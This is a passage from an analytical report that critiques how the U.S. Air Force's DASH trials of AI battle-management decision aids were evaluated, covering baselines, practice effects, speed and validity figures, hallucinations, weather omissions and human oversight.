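Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people and tools received the same package of "probably about 20 pages" before DASH 3. It contained a prose description of the commander's intent, along with spreadsheets on missiles, jammers and other equipment that gave the probability that each would defeat a given target. The operators often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company whose tool scored best had "normalized all the data," adjusted every spreadsheet and "translated all the narratives," presumably into a form its software could use.

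Normalizing data means putting it into consistent names, units and formats. In the ship case, suppose the harbor tug has 48 nautical miles to cover at 12 knots, so it arrives at 16:00. If its spreadsheet lists the speed as "12" and the software interprets that as kilometers per hour, the calculated arrival time becomes about 19:25, well after the ship hits the reef. The tool then drops the best candidate from the list without an error message, and the remaining options all look sensible.

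Ohlund's account makes it likely that preparation contributed a good deal to the best score, but it is one official's explanation of one company's result. He did not describe how the other five companies prepared, so the winner may also have had a better algorithm. He also did not say how many hours the preparation took. Any estimate of the tool's running costs should include those hours, because people would have to repeat some of the work whenever a weapon, a message format or the commander's intent changed. A real headquarters also holds far more than twenty pages of material.

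Some of the preparation for DASH 2 was less successful. Mohan told DefenseScoop that tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, which the reporter took as a sign that the Air Force could organize its data better. Companies also had trouble building a common data layer, a single store in which information from different sources has the same structure. Each team solved this differently. One team asked the Air Force to release the data files with the request for proposals so that companies could do this work before they arrived.

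That request seems sensible. When seven teams each spend part of about six coding days making the same files readable, their scores partly measure how well they did that, and the Air Force learns less about their matching algorithms. But real data won't arrive in perfect order either, and a team that handles messy files well has a skill worth buying. The Air Force would learn more about both data handling and matching by testing them separately.

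Clean data does not help if an important factor is missing. Claude gave The War Zone the example of a DASH 2 tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. To avoid this, the software needs the sensor type, the weather over the target, and a rule that connects the two. Claude told Breaking Defense that developers must include "all the right factors" and that two weeks was too short to do so with proper checks. DASH 3 did not settle whether the tools had improved on this point. Henley reports that its simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, a practice called white carding.

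### What a buyer should ask

A demonstration after two weeks can show that a tool is promising. Before paying for it, a buyer should put some further questions to the company:

- How much of the software existed before the sprint? Raft arrived with named products, and a company that adapts an existing platform has done far more than two weeks' work.
- Who prepared the data, and how long did it take? The buyer should ask the company to load a new package during the demonstration, with its own staff watching the clock.
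- What happens when the data is wrong? The package should include a speed in the wrong unit, a blank cell and an unfamiliar message. A good tool would flag all three, and a dangerous one would return a neat ranked list.
- Which factors does the tool leave out? The developers should be able to name them, and the operator should be able to see them on the screen.
- Do the stated reasons come from the calculation that produced the ranking? One check is to change a figure that the tool cites as decisive and see whether the ranking changes.
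- Does the quoted speed include the reasons, and did the company measure it on hardware that the buyer's secure network allows?
- Is the product on offer the one that the operators tested? The companies kept the rights to their code, and Claude expects a version for real use to take much longer to write. Any score from the trial belongs to the earlier version, so the buyer will need to test the new one.

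## Comparing crews with and without the software

Finney told SIGNAL Media that a new capability "has got to be measured against something" before anyone can know that it is beneficial. The DASH trials use the crews' performance without the software as a baseline. Most of the published results are comparisons with that baseline, so if it is too slow, every tool looks better than it is.

### The two runs of DASH 1

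Henley describes the design of DASH 1 more fully than that of any later trial. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training. Once the developers had written their software, the battle managers faced "similar but not identical scenarios" with the new tools, and the assessment team compared the results. The schedule called for at least eight days between the first run and the final ones.

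The scenarios had to differ because a crew that saw the same one twice could remember its answers, but different scenarios may also differ in difficulty.

In its notice to companies, the U.S. Air Force asked four questions about the crews' performance:

- How many opportunities for a decision did the team recognize, and how many did it miss?
- How fast did it decide?
- How accurate were its decisions?
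- How confident was the human operator in the solution?

The published results only partly answer questions about how people and software work together, which is the arrangement the Air Force would put into a control center. Cannon gave figures for the team's speed and for the number of problems the software answered. Henley has only "anecdotal evidence" that the tools improved confidence.

### The design of DASH 2 and DASH 3

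Jamison, citing the call for proposals, reported that for DASH 2 the Air Force again planned to judge the software by how it affected the decisions of the whole human-machine team. According to the Department of War article, the final demonstrations compared "human-only performance against human-machine performance" on speed, quantity and quality.

It is unclear how many operators worked both with and without the software. The War Zone reported that human-only teams went "head to head" with human-machine teams, which suggests two sets of people. But Carranza told DefenseScoop that he did a baseline run and then worked with the tools, so at least one operator did both.

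Even less is public about the design of DASH 3, beyond the rotation of operators and the mix of experience levels. The official results compare plans from the software with plans from people. They don't include how long people took when working with the software, although the purpose of the series was to have people and software work together.

The Air Force has not published the following for any of the three trials:

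- the number of crews
- how many times each crew ran a scenario, with and without tools
- whether one crew tried every company's tool, and in what order
- how much the results varied around the average

An average can hide slow decisions. Suppose a crew takes 14 minutes over every decision. With a new tool, it makes nine out of ten decisions in 30 seconds each, but the tenth takes 15 and a half minutes because the tool has misread a message and someone has to start again by hand. The average falls to two minutes, a seven-fold improvement, yet one decision in ten now takes longer than before, which could be dangerous if that decision concerned an incoming missile.

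The order in which crews tried the tools matters when choosing between companies. If one crew tried seven tools in a row, the seventh company had an advantage because the crew had the most practice by then.

Small samples are normal in this kind of work. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that evaluators usually test AI on massive numbers of cases, whereas a test with human users might get tens of participants at best, and that nobody has a validated simulation of human operators to make up the difference. The Air Force's small trials are therefore understandable, but readers still need to know how many people took part.

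The U.S. Air Force has kept a fuller analysis out of public view before. In March 2024, it added a report on an earlier match effectors experiment to one of its public notices, but the report was a controlled document that companies had to follow a special procedure to read. If the Air Force handled the DASH trials the same way, companies may know much more about the results than the public does.

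The Air Force has also not published any threshold for success, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure. Osborn (2026), in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the 2025 trials were meant to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools and how good the AI was. Ohlund added that all the hypotheses turned out to be true. But testing a question such as "is AI ready?" requires a threshold, for example that teams decide at least three times as fast without making more errors.

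### Practice between the runs

People usually get faster at a task the second time. Suppose a crew takes 20 minutes in its first run, without the software, and 5 minutes in its second, with it. The crew is four times as fast in the second run, but if practice alone would have cut its time to 15 minutes, the software's own gain is three-fold.

DASH crews had many chances to learn between runs. By the end they had seen the simulator, the style of the scenario and the stand-in data. They had also spent days explaining their job to programmers, which probably made them better at it.

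MASH had the same weakness in May 2026. According to DefenseScoop, Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that it completed five or six with the tool. The team had also had another week of practice, so his statement doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the tool.

The usual remedy is to alternate the order, so that half the crews start with the tool and half without it. In the invented case, practice saves a quarter of the time. If it saves the same share whether or not the crew has the tool, two equally good crews would produce these times:

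| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | Without the tool, 20 min | With the tool, 5 min |
| Crew B | With the tool, 6 min 40 s | Without the tool, 15 min |

The average is 17 minutes 30 seconds without the tool, exactly three times the average of 5 minutes 50 seconds with it. Practice no longer distorts the comparison, because each average includes one practiced run and one unpracticed run.

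Alternation works only if a crew learns as much from an aided run as from an unaided one, and that may not be true here. After working with the DASH 2 tools, Mucheberger said he was now thinking about space, naval and cyber assets. A crew that has seen such options on the tool's list can remember them later without the tool. Crew B might then finish its unaided run in 12 minutes instead of 15, and the calculated gain would drop to about 2.7-fold. Evaluators can check for this effect by comparing only the first runs, 20 minutes against 6 minutes 40 seconds. The gain is again three-fold, but this comparison is valid only if the two crews are equally good.

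Alternating the order of runs is awkward in a sprint because the tool does not exist on the first day. The organizers could first hold an unscored run without the tool for the developers to watch. In the final days, each crew would do one run with the tool and one without, and the order would alternate from crew to crew. DASH 1 had three days for its final runs, so this might have been possible there. The Department of War's description of the final demonstrations in DASH 2 could mean that the organizers did something similar, but no account gives the order of the runs.

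### Unequal scenarios and developers in the room

If the two scenarios differ in difficulty, a crew can appear to improve even if the software doesn't help. Suppose a routine problem takes a crew 5 minutes and a hard one takes 25. If half the problems in the first scenario are hard, the average is 15 minutes. If only a fifth of the problems in the second are hard, the average is 9 minutes, and the crew seems to have become about 1.7 times as fast.

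To keep differences between the scenarios from being mistaken for an effect of the software, experimenters can swap the scenarios as well as the order, so that each scenario is run equally often with and without the software. This takes at least four crews or groups of crews, which is a lot to ask of units that have to release trained operators for two weeks. An easier check is to have a separate crew run both scenarios without the software beforehand and see whether the times differ.

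Events that staff introduce by hand, such as the airfield closures in DASH 3, need the same care. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather is a "dilemma" that the crew has to discuss and work around. A closure delays a crew more if it is announced while they are finishing their plan than if it is announced at the start, so a fair comparison needs a script that fixes when staff introduce each event.

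One of the 2026 trials may have reused its scenarios. Henley quotes Ryan Hilliard of the Air Force Research Laboratory on measuring "the baseline experimental runs and the baseline runs with vendor solutions." If he meant that crews repeated a baseline scenario with the tools, both runs were equally difficult, but the crews could remember what had worked the first time.

Another complication is that developers sat beside the battle managers in the practice simulations of DASH 2. DefenseScoop does not report whether they moved away for the final runs. A developer who stayed for a scored run could point to the right button or restart a frozen program, and a crew in a real control center would not have that help.

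The developers' presence could also have slowed the baseline runs without the software. An operator who stops to explain a decision to a watching programmer takes longer to make it, so the later run with the tool looks faster. Evaluators could avoid both problems by keeping developers out of the room during scored runs and recording every request for technical help.

### The human baseline in DASH 3

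Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution about the human results in DASH 3. The organizers had taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone for their normal training" and given them one hour to solve multi-domain problems, which call for space, cyber or naval forces as well as aircraft. Some tasks, such as planning an airstrike, were familiar, but others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

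Most of the operators had trained for the Air Force's air operations, and one was the junior airman with no experience in electronic warfare. They had to work with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they knew. The organizers also deliberately put them under stress, with instructions that Ohlund summed up as "Formulate your plan, give me your plan, go go go."

A fair answer to several of the caveats is that real crews will face such problems too. Ohlund told DefenseScoop after MASH that the software has to solve multi-domain problems because "that's the reality of the future fight." A war would bring time pressure and stress, and some of the people on shift would be junior. Software that is unaffected by stress has a real advantage in those conditions, and an evaluation without stress would hide that advantage.

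The reply does not address the approximate performance figures that the crews were given. In a war, they would have the real figures, which they have used for years, so the approximations handicapped them. The data and the scenario were just as new to the software, as Breaking Defense points out, but the developers of the best-scoring tool had organized the briefing material for it beforehand, while the operators had to rely on their memories.

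Today's crews are a fair baseline for testing whether they would handle unfamiliar problems faster with software. Testing whether software plans better than people can would instead require operators who had trained for multi-domain planning and knew the data.

Testing a trained crew would also show a buyer what could be achieved without the software. The Air Force could pay for the training in other services' systems that Mucheberger said he lacked. If a course cut planning time from 19 minutes to 10, a tool that took one minute would be ten times as fast as the crew instead of nineteen times as fast, though its plans might not be better.

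One inexperienced operator can considerably raise a small group's average time. If five operators take 15 minutes each and a sixth takes 39, the average is 19 minutes. Henley writes that people "typically" took around 19 minutes, but does not say whether this is an average or a median, or whether it covers one plan or several. If it covers one, an operator working alone would finish only three plans in the hour.

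### The published figures

The table shows the speed and quantity results that officials released for 2025. The last column gives each result as a multiple of human performance where possible.

| Trial | Published result | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Average decision time down "seven-fold" | Team with software against people alone | 7 |
| DASH 1 | More than twice as many dilemmas answered | Software against people alone | Over 2 |
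| DASH 1 | Three times the number of valid solutions | Software, presumably against people alone | 3 |
| DASH 2 | About 8 seconds for 10 options, against 16 minutes for 3 | Software against people | 120 by elapsed time, 400 per option |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Software only | None |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" | Software, with no human time given | 16 |
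| DASH 2 | Thirty times the options | Software against human-only teams | 30 |
| DASH 2 | Over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour | Software from each of two companies | None |
| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | Software against people | Over 19 |
| DASH 3 | "Up to 90% faster" | Software against "traditional methods" | 10, if the time fell by 90% |

Only the first row clearly describes how long a team took to decide. Cannon said that the "human-machine team's average decision-making time" had fallen seven-fold, a cut of about 86 percent. In the next two results, he credited the additional answers to the software rather than to the team. Breaking Defense then reported that the tools had doubled the number of dilemmas humans could address. This is a stronger claim than Cannon's, because software can answer a dilemma that no operator has had time to look at.

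Even the seven-fold figure could overstate how much the tools speed up decisions. If they let a team handle small problems it used to skip, those quick decisions lower the average time, even if the hard ones take as long as before. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing times only for problems of the same kind.

### Machine time and team time

The software's answer time covers only part of the crew's job. Suppose a crew spends 16 minutes on a tasking, with one minute to read it, 13 to find options and two to choose. Software that finds the options in eight seconds makes that step almost 100 times faster. The crew still needs three minutes to read and choose, so the whole job takes 3 minutes 8 seconds, which is about five times faster than before. Choosing may also take longer when there are more options to review.

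This is why a tool can be hundreds of times faster than a person while the team using it gains much less. The two reported results for whole teams, Cannon's seven-fold figure in DASH 1 and Sochia's five or six taskings at MASH, are both in single digits. They are rough guides at best, because they involve different decisions and practice may have helped the teams, but they are still closer to what a commander would notice than the figures in the hundreds.

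Testing only the software's accuracy can also favor the tool that does worse in use. Helmer and colleagues give the example of software that is right 95 percent of the time but whose mistakes people struggle to correct. It may perform worse with a crew than software that is right 90 percent of the time but works better with its operators. If people catch none of the first tool's errors and 70 percent of the second's, the first team is right 95 percent of the time and the second 97 percent.

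### Reconciling the DASH 2 figures

The best-known numbers for DASH 2 come from Claude's remarks at the September 2025 conference. He said that people had produced three options in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in roughly eight seconds. By elapsed time, the software was 120 times faster (960 seconds ÷ 8 seconds). People took 320 seconds per option and the software took 0.8 seconds, so the software was 400 times faster per option. Breaking Defense calculated the per-option figure and led its article with it.

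The 120-fold figure better shows how much less time a crew waits for a list. The per-option figure grows with the length of the list, whether or not anyone needs the extra options. If the software had listed 100 options in the same eight seconds, it would have been 4,000 times faster per option without shortening the crew's wait.

Claude seems to have been speaking from memory. In The War Zone's version, he said, "I think it was roughly eight seconds," which is consistent with the official "less than ten seconds." Reporting from the same conference, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gave 10 seconds for one option against 16 minutes for a human, a 96-fold difference. Osborn's title implies a 60-fold speedup, from 10 minutes to 10 seconds. Carranza had said the entire process took him about 10 minutes in the baseline run. If the title draws on his estimate,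 it compares the time a person took for the whole process with the time the machine took to produce an answer.

Ohlund's "sixteen-fold" is much harder to reconcile with the other reported times. If the software needed less than ten seconds, a human time sixteen times as long would be under 2 minutes 40 seconds. Claude and Carranza both gave human times several times longer than that. The figure may describe teams using the tools, since sixteen minutes divided by sixteen is one minute, a believable time for reading a ranked list and choosing from it. But Ohlund said that "the machines made recommendations" that much faster, so this explanation would mean he described his own result wrongly. Someone may also have confused 16 minutes with a factor of 16. The Air Force has not explained the difference. Sixteen-fold is the more cautious figure to quote, and it comes from a statement to DefenseScoop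 rather than an improvised answer.

The quantities do not match each other either. Ten options against three is a little over three-fold, far below thirty-fold. More than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems is roughly 300 per problem, or 100 times the human three. The thirty-fold figure might be an average across all seven teams. If two tools gave 300 options per problem and the other five gave ten, the average would be about 93, or 31 times the human three. This is a guess, but it fits all the published numbers. Most tools would then have offered about three times as many options as people did, and the other two would account for nearly all of the thirty-fold increase.

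The published accounts do not define what counts as a separate solution. Five aircraft, five weapons and twelve departure times make 300 combinations, many of which a battle manager would regard as the same idea. Software that recalculates a list of ten options every two minutes also produces 300 in an hour. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations according to "the evolving situation," so some of the 6,000 may be updates of earlier ones. Before comparing totals, evaluators should group options that differ only in ways the crew would not care about.

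Counting the problems that received at least one good answer in time would be more useful. At Claude's rate of 16 minutes per set of options, a person working alone would get through fewer than four of the 20 problems in an hour. If the software helped a crew deal with 15 of them, that would matter far more than the length of the lists. DASH 1 produced a roughly similar figure, the count of dilemmas answered, but officials have not released one for DASH 2.

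### From 19 minutes to under one

For DASH 3, Ohlund said that the software drew up plans in under a minute and that its recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods." Henley put the human time at around 19 minutes. Those times imply a reduction of at least about 95 percent (18 ÷ 19), which is more than Ohlund's 90 percent, although "up to" normally introduces the best case.

Ohlund may have rounded down. He may also have used another baseline, since a drop from 10 minutes to one is exactly 90 percent. Or the 90 percent may refer to people working with the tools, who would then have taken about two minutes. The time of under a minute rules out the literal reading of "90% faster" as 1.9 times the speed, which would mean 10 minutes instead of 19.

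Percentages make these differences look smaller than they are. A 90 percent cut in time means ten times the speed, and a 95 percent cut means twenty times. Henley also writes of producing options in "tens of seconds." At 30 seconds, the software would be 38 times as fast as people, a cut of about 97 percent. Results are easier to compare when reports give both times in minutes and seconds and state when the clock started. In DASH 3, the clock presumably started after the developers had prepared their data.

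### Comparing one trial with another

The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and the 400-fold gain in DASH 2 are not comparable, although Breaking Defense described the DASH 2 result as radically faster. The seven-fold figure is for teams, the 400-fold figure is for software alone, and the two trials tested different decisions.

Accounts of the DASH 2 task differ. Crews and tools were matching weapons to targets, and in the official DASH 2 article Ohlund called generating courses of action (COAs) "our next experiment." But Claude referred to the DASH 2 outputs as COAs, and Breaking Defense described them as detailed plans for striking a set of targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned both matching weapons to targets and generating COAs.

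The eight seconds covered less than a full plan. According to Ohlund, the tools needed up to a minute to produce the DASH 3 plans, which accounted for risk, fuel, timing, and the mix of forces and routes. The longer time therefore doesn't show that the tools had become slower.

Human crews took 16 minutes for three weapon matches and 19 minutes for courses of action, which is surprisingly close. The DASH 2 crews may also have worked out some of the supporting forces, as Mohan's example of a hard tasking suggests. The problems in the two trials may have differed in difficulty too, but the Air Force has not published either set.

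## Judging whether a plan would work

Finding out whether a tool's plans are any good takes judges or a simulation, because timing the tool measures only its speed. In the ship case, software could draft ten rescue plans in eight seconds, and all ten could rely on a helicopter that is out of service.

Officials reported that software made errors about as often as people in the first two of the three 2025 trials, and that the best tool did far better than people in the third. The Air Force has published little about how evaluators reached these results.

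### What a quality score needs

Evaluators first need to define a valid plan. It has to be possible, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel, the times fit together and the rules permit every step. Evaluators can check most of this against data. The plan also has to make tactical sense, which is a matter of judgment. In the ship case, most planners would reject the plan that leaves the crew no way off if the tow fails, even though it is possible.

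The Air Force's phrase for DASH 3, "viable and tactically valid," seems to cover both parts. Cannon used a similar phrase after the September 2024 sprint, when he told Henley that a machine should not ignore options that are "physically possible and tactically sound." He was explaining completeness, or whether the software had considered every asset and every possible effector. A list of ten valid plans can still lack the best one, so completeness needs its own score. The Air Force listed correctness and completeness as criteria for DASH 3 but has not published the rules for scoring either.

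The score also depends on how evaluators count plans that are nearly right. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Claude said that some DASH 2 plans needed "just a little bit more" to be viable. If 40 percent of a tool's plans are ready to use, 50 percent need a small repair and 10 percent are useless, the tool scores 40 percent when evaluators count only the ready plans and 90 percent when they also count the repairable ones.

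Judges should not know whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. An officer who distrusts AI may mark machine plans down, while one who has spent two weeks helping to improve a tool may mark them up. A stressed operator might write three terse lines where software fills a page with times and fuel figures, so someone would have to copy both plans into the same short form to hide who wrote them. Two judges should also score the same plans separately, because a gap of a few points between tools means little if the judges disagree about one plan in five. The Air Force has not said who judged the plans in 2025 or whether they knew who had written them.

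The percentage of valid plans counts every failure equally. In 100 versions of the ship case, tool A might produce 97 valid plans and three that leave twelve people aboard when the ship hits the reef. Tool B might produce 90 valid plans and ten that bring the crew ashore an hour late. Tool A scores higher, but tool B is the better choice. Evaluators could instead subtract 100 points for an error that endangers lives and one point for a delay, so that A loses 300 points and B loses ten. Commanders would have to choose the weights, because they decide which risks are acceptable. The Air Force has not described any weighting of errors.

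Even careful judges can be wrong about how a plan would turn out, so evaluators should run each plan in a simulation. They need to run it several times because a good plan sometimes fails by chance. Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans this way. DASH crews also worked in a simulation, but the Air Force has not said whether it ran the scored plans there to see how they would turn out.

At 45 minutes per simulation, testing the 6,000 solutions that a DASH 2 tool could produce in an hour would take 4,500 hours, or more than six months, if they were tested one after another. *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025), a set of answers to companies from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists speed and accuracy as the main weaknesses of current methods for adjudicating courses of action (working out how they would turn out). DARPA wants simplified simulations that run many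 times faster than real time. At 100 times real time, the 6,000 tests would take 45 hours. But a plan can pass a simplified simulation and still fail in the field if it depends on something the simulation leaves out.

### Errors "on par" in DASH 1

After DASH 1, Cannon told Henley that "machine answer errors were on par with human error." He also said that the tools had generated three times the number of valid solutions, meaning BattleEffects. He gave no error rate for either people or machines, and "on par" could refer to the rate or the number of errors. The difference matters when software produces more answers, as these invented figures show:

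| | Valid answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Software with the same error rate | 24 | 6 | 20% |
| Software with the same number of errors | 24 | 2 | 8% |

Breaking Defense wrote that the AI had made no more mistakes than humans, which sounds like a count of mistakes. SIGNAL Media reported the similar result in DASH 2 as "error rates", and Cannon probably meant a rate too. If the rates were equal, the crew had three times as many wrong answers to find.

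Matching the human error rate after six days of coding would be impressive if people were wrong 5 percent of the time, but not if they were wrong half the time. In DASH 3, which involved a different task, slightly more than half of the human plans failed.

The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and answered more than twice as many dilemmas. If both figures cover the same runs, it produced at most one and a half times as many valid solutions per dilemma answered, so its lead came more from answering dilemmas that people had not answered than from finding more valid solutions to each one.

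Cannon's statement about errors covers only the machine's answers, so it remains unknown whether crews made fewer mistakes when they had the tools.

### Two accounts of DASH 2

The Department of War article described the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as "on par with human performance." It added that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The article's title says the experiment boosted accuracy, but nothing in the text supports this. Crews may have been more accurate with the tools than without them, but officials have not released a figure.

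Claude told reporters a few days later that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs." Breaking Defense contrasted this with DASH 1 and wrote that Claude was confident the error rate would come "back down", which implies that it had risen, but Claude does not seem to have said so. In his published remarks, he compared people and software only on speed and the number of options, and did not mention how many of the human options were viable.

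The two accounts can therefore both be true. If 70 percent of the human options were valid, a tool at 70 percent would be on par with people, and three in ten of its options would still not work. The accounts would conflict only if nearly all the human options were valid. The Air Force could settle the question by publishing the human score. Claude's remark is more useful to an operator, who needs to know whether the recommendation on the screen will work.

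Even if the software is as accurate as humans, its longer lists also contain more bad options to find. At 70 percent validity, a human list of three contains about one bad option, a machine list of ten contains three, and a list of 300 contains 90. Bad options at the bottom of the ranking do little damage, but one at the top is dangerous even if the rest of the list is sound. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often the first option is valid and how often the operator's choice is valid.

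The single adjustment would have removed more than two-thirds of that tool's failures, so those failures had a common cause. That made the tool easier for its developers to fix, but it also means that one coding mistake can ruin many plans at once and give every crew using the tool the same bad advice. Human errors are usually more varied, so a colleague has a better chance of noticing them.

According to the article, the change "would have" raised the score, so someone apparently estimated the effect afterward. A fix that developers choose after seeing the failures will usually help with those same failures. The tool would have to score 90 percent on new problems before anyone could credit it with that result.

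### The best tool and the human figure in DASH 3

Ohlund told Henley that "the best in machine-class solutions" in DASH 3 showed 97 percent viability and tactical validity, and Henley gives 48 percent for people. The 97 percent score belongs to a single tool, because Ohlund credited it to "that particular company" in his follow-up interview with Breaking Defense. The human figure seems to cover the operators as a group.

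The comparison is therefore between the best performer in one group and the general performance of another, and a best score usually includes some luck. If seven tools each produced valid plans exactly 80 percent of the time, and an evaluator scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average just under 27, or about 89 percent, by chance alone. In about one such test in 14, the top tool would get at least 29 right, or about 97 percent or more. In a second test, that tool would most likely score around 80 percent.

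Luck of this kind can explain only about 12 points of the 49-point gap. If all seven tools were no better than the people, at 48 percent, and each judged 30 plans, the top score would average about 60 percent. The chance that any of the seven would get 29 or more right is below one in ten million.

Those calculations assume 30 plans per tool, but the real number is not public. If 97 percent is the share of plans that passed, rounded to a whole number, the evaluators must have scored at least 29 plans, since one failure in 28 gives 96 percent. The smallest number of human plans that gives 48 percent is 21, with ten valid. With samples that small, the 95 percent uncertainty ranges would be about 83 to 99 percent for the tool and 28 to 68 percent for people, which do not overlap. However, these ranges treat each plan as independent evidence. If the tool's 29 plans dealt with only four problems,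 they would probably share strengths and weaknesses, and the evidence would be much weaker.

The best tool probably produced better plans than these operators did on these problems, unless the scoring favored the machine. The operators' unfamiliarity with the task and data, and the winning company's thorough preparation, may explain part of the gap.

The result is little evidence of how the other tools performed. If the remaining six averaged 40 percent, the average for all seven would be 48 percent, the same as for people. A buyer who picked one of the seven without seeing the scores could then expect no improvement over the crews. The 40 percent figure is invented, but it is consistent with everything officials have published. Breaking Defense reported only that "at least one" of the algorithms had made fewer errors than the humans.

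Another useful measure would be the number of problems that received at least one valid plan. If a crew offers three plans and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is about 86 percent (1 − 0.52³). By that measure, the crew is much closer to the best tool, although someone still has to recognize the valid plan, and drafting three takes longer. Real plans for the same problem would not be independent, so the true chance is probably below 86 percent.

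Several unpublished figures would make the comparison much easier to judge:

- **Every tool's score**, with the number of problems and plans behind it. This would show whether the winner was exceptional or typical.
- **Each operator's score.** An evaluator could then compare the best tool with the best operator, and see how far the inexperienced airman lowered the human average.
- **The score of operators working with the tools.** Nguyen described the AI's output as a starting point to build from, so a crew might turn an invalid draft into a valid plan, or spoil a good one.
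- **The winner's score on a second set of problems**, which would remove most of the luck.

The Air Force had a chance to repeat the measurement in its 2026 trials, but it has not released any validity figures from them. Discussing MASH with DefenseScoop, Ohlund reported faster decisions and said the trial validated the potential for many more "viable options", but did not say how many of the options were viable. Henley's official account of the July trial mentions "process execution metrics", which seem to describe how the crew carried out its work rather than whether its plans would succeed.

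Ohlund also told Henley that the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems in which there is "no perfect answer." Judges will find it harder to mark plans for these problems as valid or invalid. They could instead choose the better of two plans for the same problem, without knowing how each was produced. A tool's score would be the share of comparisons in which judges chose its plan.

### Invented facts and missing factors

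A plan can fail because it includes something false, such as a hallucinated tanker, or because it omits a relevant fact. In the example Claude gave The War Zone, the tool proposes an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The weapon and the target are both real, but the tool has left out the cloud.

The War Zone's headline nevertheless attributes the DASH 2 errors to "hallucinations", a word absent from the remarks it quotes from Claude. The distinction matters to buyers because hallucinations and other errors have different causes. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only generative AI hallucinates, but that all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias. For example, he said, a targeting model trained on historical information would be biased toward the past. A buyer who avoids language models may therefore avoid hallucinations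 but still get tools that fail to account for the weather.

Software can catch many invented facts by comparing every aircraft, base and weapon in a plan with the official list and rejecting any that are missing from it. Omissions are harder to find because there is no false entry to look up. To check for them, developers would have to specify which facts the decision depends on, and if they had thought of the cloud, they could have put it in the planning tool as well.

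People have similar difficulty. An infrared seeker homes in on heat, and thick cloud can hide that heat from it. To notice the mistake, an operator has to know how the weapon is guided, remember that there is cloud over the target and connect the two. Everything on the screen may look correct, including the range and the chance of destroying the target. The same recommendation would be right on a clear day, so the operator may have seen it succeed many times. Breaking Defense contrasted the subtle errors of DASH 2 with obvious blunders, such as sending tanks on an air mission, and said that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

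Luke Cropsey, now a major general, suggested at the same September 2025 conference that the Air Force restrict AI to narrow uses at first. Operators would then have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and could second-guess the AI. That is sensible for a task such as planning an ordinary airstrike, but it would help less with the unfamiliar multi-domain problems in DASH 3.

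Ohlund told Henley that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH 3. According to Henley, the developers had designed their tools to reduce the risk, and the organizers monitored the outputs. Breaking Defense says that basing a model's answers on a clearly defined set of checked data, as the briefing package allowed, is a well-documented way to prevent hallucinations. Ohlund's statement is therefore believable, but its value depends on how many outputs the monitors examined and how many of the tools used language models, neither of which is public. If monitors check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 60 hallucinations an hour at 6,000 outputs an hour.

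Ohlund must also have been using a narrow definition of hallucinations. Henley explains them as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which would cover the infrared weapon and presumably the 3 percent of plans that the best tool got wrong. Ohlund's statement makes sense if he meant only invented facts, but then it doesn't address omissions, the problem Claude had described after DASH 2.

### Weather in the trials

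DASH 3 was a poor test of whether developers had solved the weather problem, because staff announced closures and delays by hand. Officials disagree about how much weather mattered in the trial. Ohlund told Henley that it "wasn't a primary focus", while SIGNAL Media reports Finney as saying that weather data was a key focus. They may have meant different things, since Finney was describing a problem for the crew and Ohlund was talking about adding weather data to future decision-making models.

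Handling an announced closure tests only a small part of what a planner needs to know about weather. Once told that an airfield will be shut until 15:00, the software can treat it like an airfield with a damaged runway, without working out what a forecast means for a particular sensor or aircraft. In the ship case, a tool might correctly rule out a helicopter whose base has closed, but fail to detect that the wind over the ship will exceed a helicopter's limit at 15:30, just as the helicopter lowers the towing specialists.

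It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the tools received these announcements as data or only the crew heard them. If only the crew heard them, a tool could keep proposing flights from a closed airfield, and its score would depend on whether the judges counted those plans as failures.

If a simulation leaves out clouds, an infrared weapon will find its target every time, and the plan that Claude warned about will pass a test against simulated outcomes. A judge who knows the forecast might reject the plan, but only by spotting the same subtle error that an operator could miss. The 97 percent score therefore cannot show how the tool would perform in bad weather.

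Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather is hard to code for, and that forces spread across the Indo-Pacific's long distances meet more weather patterns and local climates. A tool for that region would have to account for different conditions at the base, along the route and over the target.

Evaluators could easily test for the infrared error, even without a better simulation, by giving a tool the same problem twice and changing only the forecast, from clear skies to thick cloud over the target. If the tool ranks the infrared weapon first both times, its ranking probably doesn't account for the cloud. The same method would work for wind, icing or any other factor the developers say they included.

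## Keeping human judgment in the decision

Officials describe the DASH tools as aids to a person who makes the final decision. "Human in the loop" is the usual term for requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The term covers anything from carefully checking a plan's fuel and timing to clicking the first option in a list. How much the person contributes depends on what they check, how long they have and whether they know enough to spot a fault.

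### What the operators did

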